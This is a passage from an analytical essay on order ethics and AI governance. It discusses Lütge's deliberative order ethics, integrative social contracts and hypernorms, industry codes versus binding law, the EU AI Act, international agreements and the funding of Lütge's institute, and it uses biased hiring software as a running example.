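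The case for a common rule holds only if no employer can earn trust on its own. If a credible seal let applicants recognise careful employers, one of them could collect the €3.50 without any agreement with its rivals. Some bias also hurts the employer. If its program overlooks good women, it misses out on good staff, so it has a selfish reason to fix the program. Deliberative order ethics is most useful for safeguards that mainly benefit others, such as giving reasons to people the employer will never hire.

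Applicants also differ in a way the figures don't show. A man whom biased software has favoured may lose more from the audit than he gains from the right to a review. Order ethicists reject the veil of ignorance, so they can't expect him to overlook this. In his own judgment the rule makes him worse off, and if his consent counts, he can veto it. Order ethicists could reply that he never had a right to the advantage, but they would then need some standard for what people may claim as their own when they bargain.

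### Who takes part and what counts as consent

Häußermann and Lütge leave open who counts as affected, what consent requires and how to deal with unequal power. The answers to these questions largely determine what the deliberation will achieve.

Hiring software affects the people it ranks, people who never apply because they expect it to reject them, and small firms that cannot afford audits. Defining the affected parties narrowly makes agreement easier by leaving out people who would object, while a broad definition may include so many interests that no rule benefits all of them. The parties can't settle who counts as affected by deliberating, because somebody must first decide who takes part.

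Getting applicants' consent is just as difficult. They are scattered, and the group changes from month to month as people find work. They could hardly all attend, so someone would have to speak for them. A trade union might, but it may care more about members who already have jobs. Häußermann and Lütge would also have to choose between the actual agreement of such representatives and the agreement that reasonable applicants would give. Actual agreement lets any group hold out for a better deal. Hypothetical agreement requires whoever runs the procedure to judge what is reasonable, and people disagree about that too.

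The weaker side has the most at stake if talks fail. Since existing rules stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, employers could go on using their software as the law permits. Unlike a person looking for work, they can wait. Employers could therefore insist on a rule under which applicants gain ten cents instead of €3, and it would still pass the test of mutual advantage.

Applicants also usually don't know how a program ranked them, and often don't know that one was involved. Buhmann and Fieseler argue in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* that opaque AI undermines trust and some of the conditions for deliberation. They want people in the AI industry to engage with experts and non-experts in different settings, so that the public can reach well-informed judgements about systems it can't inspect. This would at least help applicants ask the right questions, but the industry would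 control much of what they learn. Even when informed, people with no bargaining power would still have little to offer.

Order ethicists could deal with part of the problem by setting rules for the deliberation. These could require employers to disclose error rates before talks begin, let an independent chair decide who attends, and impose a strict default until the parties agree on a better rule. If the default made employers read every application by hand, they would be the ones in a hurry to agree. But whoever set the default would decide much of the outcome before the deliberation started.

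### Does deliberation bring back a moral surplus?

Lütge denied that society depends on the rational motivation Habermas describes. A theory that requires companies and applicants to deliberate seems to rely on something similar. If they merely bargain, an employer will hide its error rates and exaggerate its costs. Deliberation can do better only if the participants are fairly honest, listen to one another and sometimes change their minds. These capabilities look like what Lütge calls a moral surplus.

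Lütge's own earlier work with Armbrüster and Müller adds to this difficulty. They divide social contract theories into two branches and reserve the name "contractualism" for the one in which contracts work only if the parties have certain moral capabilities. They consider this branch closer to discourse ethics, the tradition to which Habermas belongs, and draw order ethics from the other branch, which starts from self-interest. Häußermann and Lütge nevertheless base deliberative order ethics on "contractualism". They may be using the word in its broad sense, but if they mean the narrow one, they also accept that contracts require those moral capabilities.

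An order ethicist could try to replace the capabilities with incentives. A fine for false statements reduces the disadvantage of being honest, and if all employers must disclose, none gives away secrets while its rivals keep theirs. Such rules can do much to make people truthful about things an auditor can check, but less to make an employer take an applicant's complaint seriously or think of a trade-off that nobody had proposed.

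Judgement is also needed after the agreement. Employers might satisfy a duty to give reasons by sending everyone the same vague sentence. Lange (2025), in *Beyond the Ivory Tower?*, argues that companies need sharper ethical judgement in such "grey areas", where the law gives no definite answer. Deliberative order ethics therefore seems to need a modest moral surplus, so Lütge could no longer claim that rules and self-interest are enough. The damage to his position is limited, because listening properly at a few meetings takes a company little effort, and his argument about erosion applies mainly to virtues that put people at a lasting disadvantage.

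### Local agreements and hypernorms

The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee had earlier proposed another way to combine local agreements with ethics, which they call integrative social contracts theory. *Precis for Ties that Bind* (2000) describes industries, companies and economic systems as moral communities held together by often unspoken understandings. A deeper, universal contract underlies these understandings.

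Scherer (2015) explains in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* how the two levels fit together. The local contracts are real, though often informal, and a community may set its own standards within a "moral free space". The universal contract is a hypothetical one that all rational people would accept. It limits the free space through hypernorms, which are principles so basic that people can use them to judge all other norms. Some hypernorms protect the right to leave a community or to speak up in it. Others support institutions, such as property and fair treatment under the law, and a third group consists of fundamental ideas of the right and the good.

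Suppose all the employers in a town agree to let their software reject women who might soon have children. Each saves money, and none loses staff to a rival that treats women more fairly. Donaldson and Dunfee can reject the agreement, even if every employer is content with it, because it violates a principle against discrimination. Managers can apply their theory without first holding a meeting, and it protects people whom the local community has left out.

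Showing that a principle is a hypernorm is difficult. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven kinds of supporting evidence, including the laws of many countries, the teachings of major religions and the standards of global industries, and three kinds of counterevidence. Scherer objects that the list seems ad hoc and gives no weights for conflicting evidence. He adds that many of the sources reflect the power of those who shaped them. In one of Donaldson and Dunfee's own cases, workers at a Korean plant refused to wear helmets because of local custom, and Scherer finds it unclear why international safety standards should or should not prevail. Dunfee conceded in 2006 that some people who applied the theory had serious trouble identifying hypernorms.

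Order ethicists have a more basic objection, which they also raise against utilitarianism. A hypernorm is a third standard that neither side has to accept. Lütge, Armbrüster and Müller would instead look for a rule change that benefits both sides. This approach assumes less and gives both sides a reason to comply. It also suits AI well, because people have had little time to form common standards for it. But mutual advantage is also a standard, and some people reject it. They may believe, for example, that employers owe applicants an explanation even if doing so leaves the employers worse off.

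Other writers have tried to repair the theory. Freeman and Harris (2009), in *Creating Ties That Bind*, argue for exploring the process that connects local contracts to hypernorms. Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith (2019), in *The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms*, keep hypernorms because they guide managers, but want to justify them through discourse. Deliberative order ethics also offers a process, which gives it an advantage over the original theory. It still needs a limit on what the participants may agree to, as the example of the town's employers shows.

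### Constitutional rights as a limit

Häußermann and Lütge find this limit in constitutional rights, which form the base for local agreements. In the hiring example, these rights rule out the agreement against women. They also explain why a man whom biased software has favoured can't demand compensation for losing his advantage. In both cases, the rights settle a moral conflict even though the parties to the local agreement didn't choose them, which makes them look very much like hypernorms.

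Buchanan's theory provides an answer. According to Lütge, Armbrüster and Müller, Buchanan holds that people grant rights to one another through a constitutional contract, whereas John Locke thought God had fixed them. A right against discrimination would then rest on an earlier and wider agreement that includes the women in the town, and a few employers may not cancel it among themselves. On this view such rights override the local rule but still depend on agreement, so order ethicists can use them consistently.

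The answer depends on how good the constitution is. Most people never agreed to theirs, and many constitutional rights bind the state more directly than private employers, so applicants need ordinary laws against discrimination as well. Buchanan also held that nobody can know in advance which rights a community would grant. Two countries could therefore both reach a genuine agreement and protect applicants very differently.

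Scherer recalls that Donaldson and Dunfee discussed Saudi laws and customs that prohibited women from driving. An order ethicist can criticise such a ban without a hypernorm, since women who lose by it have no reason to consent. But men who benefit from the ban would have no reason to consent to its repeal, so the ban stays if existing rules remain in force until everyone agrees to change them. A company that sold hiring software for drivers in such a country could obey the constitution and still exclude every woman. Häußermann and Lütge would need a principle independent of the country's constitution to call that wrong.

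## Who should make and enforce the rules for AI

A rule for hiring software changes little unless someone enforces it, and deliberative order ethics does not settle who should. Companies could enforce their own code, a state could pass a binding law, or several states could agree on common rules. Order ethicists can find reasons for all three, and Lütge himself has studied self-regulation by companies.

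### Rules agreed within an industry

Companies know their products better than a ministry does, and an industry association can revise a code of conduct in months, while a parliament may need years. A code can also apply wherever its members do business. These advantages matter a great deal in AI because the technology changes fast. Companies may also sincerely want a code, since many would behave better if they could be sure their rivals would too.

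The obvious weakness of such promises is that no court punishes a company for breaking them. Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge examined this problem in *Voluntary agreements between competitors* (2017), an exploratory laboratory experiment in which participants competed and could then harm their opponents. A commitment that everyone could see, but that took effect only with a low probability, substantially reduced conflict. Participants mainly harmed opponents who had refused to commit, and they used their own commitments to show their intentions rather than to put opponents off their guard.

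The result is encouraging for voluntary codes but fits poorly with Lütge's theory. If a commitment rarely takes effect, a purely self-interested competitor would make it and then cheat. Participants did not generally do so, which suggests that honesty partly explains behavior that order ethicists attribute to incentives. The commitments also protected competitors from each other, whereas an AI company's code would mainly protect outsiders, such as job applicants, who can hardly retaliate. Jauernig and colleagues cite a 2005 article by J. J. Arnett on tobacco companies that violated their own code for cigarette advertising.

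In *Conditions of Collective Commitment in Sector-Specific Coordinated Governance Initiatives* (2017), Van Schoor and Luetge studied three industry initiatives against corruption and named order ethics as their framework. Between May 2014 and February 2015 they interviewed 20 people, of whom ten represented members, five worked for the initiatives and five were independent. Bribery suits the theory well because most companies would rather not pay bribes, but each fears losing business to rivals who do.

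| Initiative | What prompted it | How it checks compliance | Harshest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Management of the Bavarian Construction Industry | A corruption scandal and the threat of exclusion from public contracts | Outside audit every three years | Expulsion |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | A public campaign, and a crisis at BP | Independent validation of member countries | Permanent delisting |
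| Maritime Anti-Corruption Network | The UK Bribery Act | Self-assessment by members | Expulsion |

BP faced a crisis after it published, on its own, what it had paid the Angolan government for concessions. The British government then launched the transparency initiative with campaigners and other companies so that the whole industry would disclose its payments. The other two initiatives began when companies feared a penalty, and Van Schoor and Luetge think it unlikely that these two would exist without that threat. They also note that companies that give ethical reasons for joining almost always have economic reasons too.

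The threat of expulsion deters a company only if it would lose a lot by being expelled. Suppose a bribe earns a builder €100,000 and the association discovers one bribe in ten. Expulsion must then cost the builder more than €1 million to deter the bribe, and a small firm without a well-known name may not have that much reputation to lose. In Bavaria, the authorities can make such a compliance programme a condition for public contracts. A builder who depends on these contracts could easily lose more than €1 million, but most of the penalty would then come from the state.

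Van Schoor and Luetge identify five factors behind the initiatives' success: supportive institutions, attention to local conditions, effective enforcement, a varied group of companies and lasting commitment. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they relied mainly on the perceptions of people involved, most of whom considered their own initiative successful. They say they cannot show that corruption fell. They also studied only initiatives that were still running, so they could not check whether failed ones lacked these factors. Lütge was also close to the subject. According to TUM, he was vice-chairman of the ethics committee of the Bavarian Construction Industry Association from 2010 to 2019.

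The study is more convincing on how such initiatives start. If companies write rules under threat of legislation, an industry code for AI is most likely to work while legislators are visibly ready to replace it with a law. Van Schoor and Luetge conclude that such initiatives can make up for weak rules only temporarily.

### Binding state law

A law also binds companies that would never join an industry association, and a legislature must answer to voters who have no seat on an industry's committee. Wörsdörfer (2023) makes this case in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, writing as an ordoliberal and counting Häußermann and Lütge as contemporary members of that tradition. He argues that the debate on AI relies too much on corporate self-regulation, which lacks monitoring, enforcement and sanctions.

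Many documents already set out principles for AI. Wörsdörfer cites a review of 36 prominent ones, all of which mentioned fairness, while 97 percent mentioned privacy and 97 percent mentioned accountability. He thinks companies can use such documents to appear responsible without changing their conduct, and he gives the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as an example of non-binding rules without adequate governance. He proposes a "digital bill of rights" supported by binding law and by a competition policy that limits the power of large technology companies.

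Lütge could accept much of this, since he too considers company-made rules a second-best solution. He and Wörsdörfer disagree more deeply about what justifies a rule. Wörsdörfer follows Walter Eucken, a founder of ordoliberalism, who held with Kant that human beings have a dignity no one may trade away. On this view, a job applicant has a claim to a human review of an automated decision even if employers gain nothing by granting it. Under Lütge's test of mutual advantage, the applicant has no such claim unless both sides benefit. Wörsdörfer's foundation is clearly safer for people with little to bargain with, though he has to defend it against people who do not share it.

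Competition policy poses a problem for both approaches. Breaking up a dominant company reduces its power over customers and lawmakers, but it also creates more rivals that might cut back on safety to get ahead, as in the example of the two firms. More competition therefore makes binding safety rules more necessary.

Ordoliberals also prefer general rules to case-by-case decisions, which give lobbyists a chance to influence the outcome. This preference is hard to maintain with AI. A rule that systems must be safe is general, but someone has to decide whether a particular system is safe, often with information that only its maker has. Wörsdörfer calls for more effective oversight, and any overseer will need much of the discretion that ordoliberals want to avoid.

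The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt at binding law. It sorts AI systems by risk and treats hiring software as high-risk. Wörsdörfer, writing when the Act was still a proposal, thought it needed a fundamental overhaul. The Act's reach remains in dispute. Europa-Universität Viadrina's *Nacktbilder per Klick, KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* ("Nude Images at a Click, AI Agents out of Control", 2026) has a subtitle about what the Act can and cannot yet achieve.

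### From a driving code to a driving law

Lütge helped make rules for one kind of AI as a member of the German transport ministry's ethics committee on automated and connected driving, which he joined in 2016. He described its work in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The code ranks human life above property and animals. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving contains similar requirements for accident-avoidance systems.

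The driving rules fit order ethics well, although this is an inference from how the rules work. Suppose one carmaker advertises a car that always protects its passengers, whatever happens to pedestrians. Many buyers might prefer it, and a carmaker that gave pedestrians equal weight would lose sales. A common rule removes this advantage while leaving companies free to compete on price, comfort and range. The committee's code had no sanctions, so it needed the law to enforce such a rule by denying approval to cars that fail the requirements.

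Pedestrians, who are not customers of the carmaker, also gain from the rule. The state acted for them, and an association of carmakers would have had less reason to do so. But mutual advantage does not obviously justify the ban on choosing by age. A young person might do better under a rule that favoured the young, and so could withhold consent. The ban usually rests on equal human dignity, a principle closer to Wörsdörfer's Kantian position than to a bargain.

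Lütge returned to the subject with Alexander Kriebitz and Raphael Max in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving: Why Ethics Still Matters* (2022). An order ethicist would expect ethics to matter even after a law is passed, because a law is an incomplete contract. Engineers still have to decide how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to lower the risk to its passengers.

### The ordonomic alternative

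Ordonomics is a related approach developed mainly by the economist Ingo Pies, who has also written with Homann. Hedfeld applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socio-Economic Dilemma* (2026). He distinguishes three levels: actors follow rules, institutions set them, and public debate finds new ones. He thinks modern societies place too many moral demands on individuals and expect too little political involvement from citizens. For example, people blame a manager for automating jobs when they could be demanding better rules for retraining and social insurance.

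In Hedfeld's account of hiring, vendors profit from secret algorithms and employers save time, while applicants bear the risk of bias. He proposes making fairness something auditors can check and buyers will pay for. Developers would document their models and data, employers would give auditors access, and regulators would set the thresholds. Certificates and clauses in procurement contracts would reward companies that do well.

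This diagnosis is almost the same as Lütge's and differs mainly in emphasis. Lütge's basic distinction is between rules and moves, and he justifies a rule by the consent of the people it binds. Hedfeld treats public debate as a separate level and concentrates on how to win people over to a reform. He uses what Pies calls "outbidding" arguments, which show opponents that a change would serve their interests better than the present rules do. Häußermann and Lütge moved closer to this when they added deliberation, but they bring together the people affected by one business practice, whereas Hedfeld means debate across society.

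Ordonomics also usefully distinguishes desirable from undesirable dilemmas. Competition that pushes companies to innovate is a desirable dilemma if institutions help the losers adjust, but it becomes undesirable when nobody shares the gains or helps people through the change. Hedfeld thinks Denmark and the Netherlands, with their vocational training and portable social insurance, can absorb automation better than countries that rely mainly on deregulated labour markets.

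However, he is too optimistic in saying that the AI Act creates a predictable playing field on which ethical performance becomes a competitive advantage. A law that binds all companies equally removes the disadvantage of behaving well, as order ethicists want, but it gives no company an advantage over a rival that also complies. Companies would gain an advantage only if customers noticed and rewarded them for doing more than the law requires.

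### Agreement between states

National laws apply within a country's borders, but AI companies can move. Wörsdörfer warns of "ethics shopping", in which companies take their work to countries with laxer standards. Governments then face the same temptation as competing firms. A country that requires costly safety tests may lose investment to one that does not, although both might prefer that every country require them. The best argument for an international agreement is that it could change the incentives for all countries at once.

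Kriebitz and Lütge wrote about the subject in *International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence – A Problem Statement* (2022). One can easily infer from Lütge's theory that the problem is a dilemma between states, since he had long argued that globalisation leaves gaps that no world legislature can close.

Their earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), takes a different approach to business across borders. Its connection with order ethics is also an inference. Häußermann and Lütge's appeal to constitutional rights fails where a constitution permits discrimination. Human rights could provide the missing protection, because they apply to the women whom a country's own laws exclude. An order ethicist would still have to explain why a government that benefits from the exclusion should accept those rights.

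The main weakness of an agreement between states is enforcement. Van Schoor and Luetge suggest that one way to reduce this problem is a national law that also applies to conduct abroad. The UK Bribery Act is such a law, and led shipping companies from many countries to form a network. The AI Act has some of the same force because it also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the European Union.

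Another possible model is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers oil, gas and mining. Countries join voluntarily, but once they do, the companies operating there must take part. An international board sets the standard, and national groups of officials, companies and campaigners apply it. The board can downgrade, suspend or delist a country that fails to meet the standard. A similar body for AI could publish which governments test powerful systems and which do not.

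Van Schoor and Luetge also report reasons why such a body might disappoint. Some thoroughly corrupt governments joined the initiative because donors expected them to. In 2017 the United States, whose leadership had encouraged similar reforms in Europe and Canada, repealed a rule that would have made extractive companies disclose their payments to foreign governments. Most of the leading AI companies are in a few countries, so the withdrawal of one of those countries could do even more damage.

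### When competitors may not agree

Companies that want a common rule may not be free to make one. For example, leading representatives of the AI industry have called for stricter rules and slower development. The researcher Sebastian Koth discusses this call in the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*; the example is not taken from Lütge's writings. If several companies agreed to slow down, their customers might object that competitors had conspired to withhold better products. The companies might then need the state's permission, such as a limited waiver of antitrust law, to agree safely on a pace.

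The interview with Koth starts from the apparent contradiction that companies are asking for rules that could restrict them. Order ethics explains this by noting that a company may welcome a restriction if it also binds its rivals. But the same explanation applies to price-fixing. Suppose a slowdown saves four companies 1 each but leaves their subscribers worse off by 6 in total, because better products arrive later. The net result is a loss of 2, unless the slowdown also makes the world safer by an amount worth 10, in which case it is a gain of 8. The companies gain 4 either way, so their support for the slowdown does not show whether it improves safety.

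Someone who does not profit from the agreement therefore has to examine it. To pass the test of mutual advantage, the agreement must benefit subscribers too, perhaps through their own share of the added safety. So the state has to let competitors discuss safety but stop them from using the talks to divide the market. Van Schoor and Luetge note that similar companies collude more easily, and the handful of leading AI companies are quite similar.

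A general exemption from antitrust law would let AI companies cooperate on safety but would not protect competition. From the standpoint of order ethics, guidance from regulators seems better, because it could let companies share test results and agree on minimum safety checks while forbidding them to discuss prices or release dates. A mandatory slowdown would be for a legislature to decide, since it can consider people outside the industry.

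### Lütge's own place and his institute's incentives

Lütge's position, inferred from his theory, is closest to support for binding law. With van Schoor, he argues that a well-designed framework should be the first remedy for corruption, and that companies should step in where it fails. Applied to AI, this would make industry codes a stopgap and international agreement the long-term aim for problems that cross borders. Companies' experience could still inform the drafting of the rules. A 2024 interview with Lütge, listed on his institute's press page (IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads*), is headlined, in German, with advice against devising ethics guidelines at a desk, remote from practice.

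Much of his recent public work is international. TUM's *Selected Presentations Prof. Christoph Lütge* lists his participation in three 2025 events: a UNESCO round table at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a panel on AI and the protection of civilians at the Munich Security Conference, and a consultation on AI and human rights in Oxford. He has also held advisory posts at Chinese research institutes for AI governance since 2021. The 2026 entries on the institute's press page include an article about rebellious machines and AI out of control. Taking part in such events does not commit him to a view of the EU AI Act or of how to govern the most advanced systems.

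Researchers who advise on rules have incentives of their own. Lütge's institute opened in 2019 with a gift of 7.5 million dollars from Facebook, which has a large interest in how governments regulate AI. Times Higher Education reported that the institute faced questions about its independence, and a Tagesspiegel headline from the same year used the phrase "ethics washing machines". The critics' worry applies even if Facebook gives no orders, because researchers who hope for another grant may avoid certain subjects on their own, and the company gains a reputation for taking ethics seriously whatever they publish.

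The institute's best reply is that a donor without control over topics, appointments or publications cannot buy results, and that researchers who appeared to sell them would lose the reputation on which their careers depend. This argument from incentives is respectable, and stronger than an appeal to the researchers' integrity, at least for order ethicists, who would not accept such an appeal from a company. They should ask about the terms of the gift. A critical study puts no money at risk if the donor has paid everything at the start, but it could cost the institute the remaining instalments if the donor pays yearly and may stop. Several donors with competing interests, a public contract and outside control over appointments would all reduce the pressure to avoid criticism.

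None of this shows that the money changed Lütge's views. He defended competition and the pursuit of profit years before Facebook's gift, in *Wirtschaftsethik ohne Illusionen* and other works. But a company could choose to fund a scholar because it already liked the scholar's views, and a rule that protects researchers from interference after the gift doesn't prevent that.
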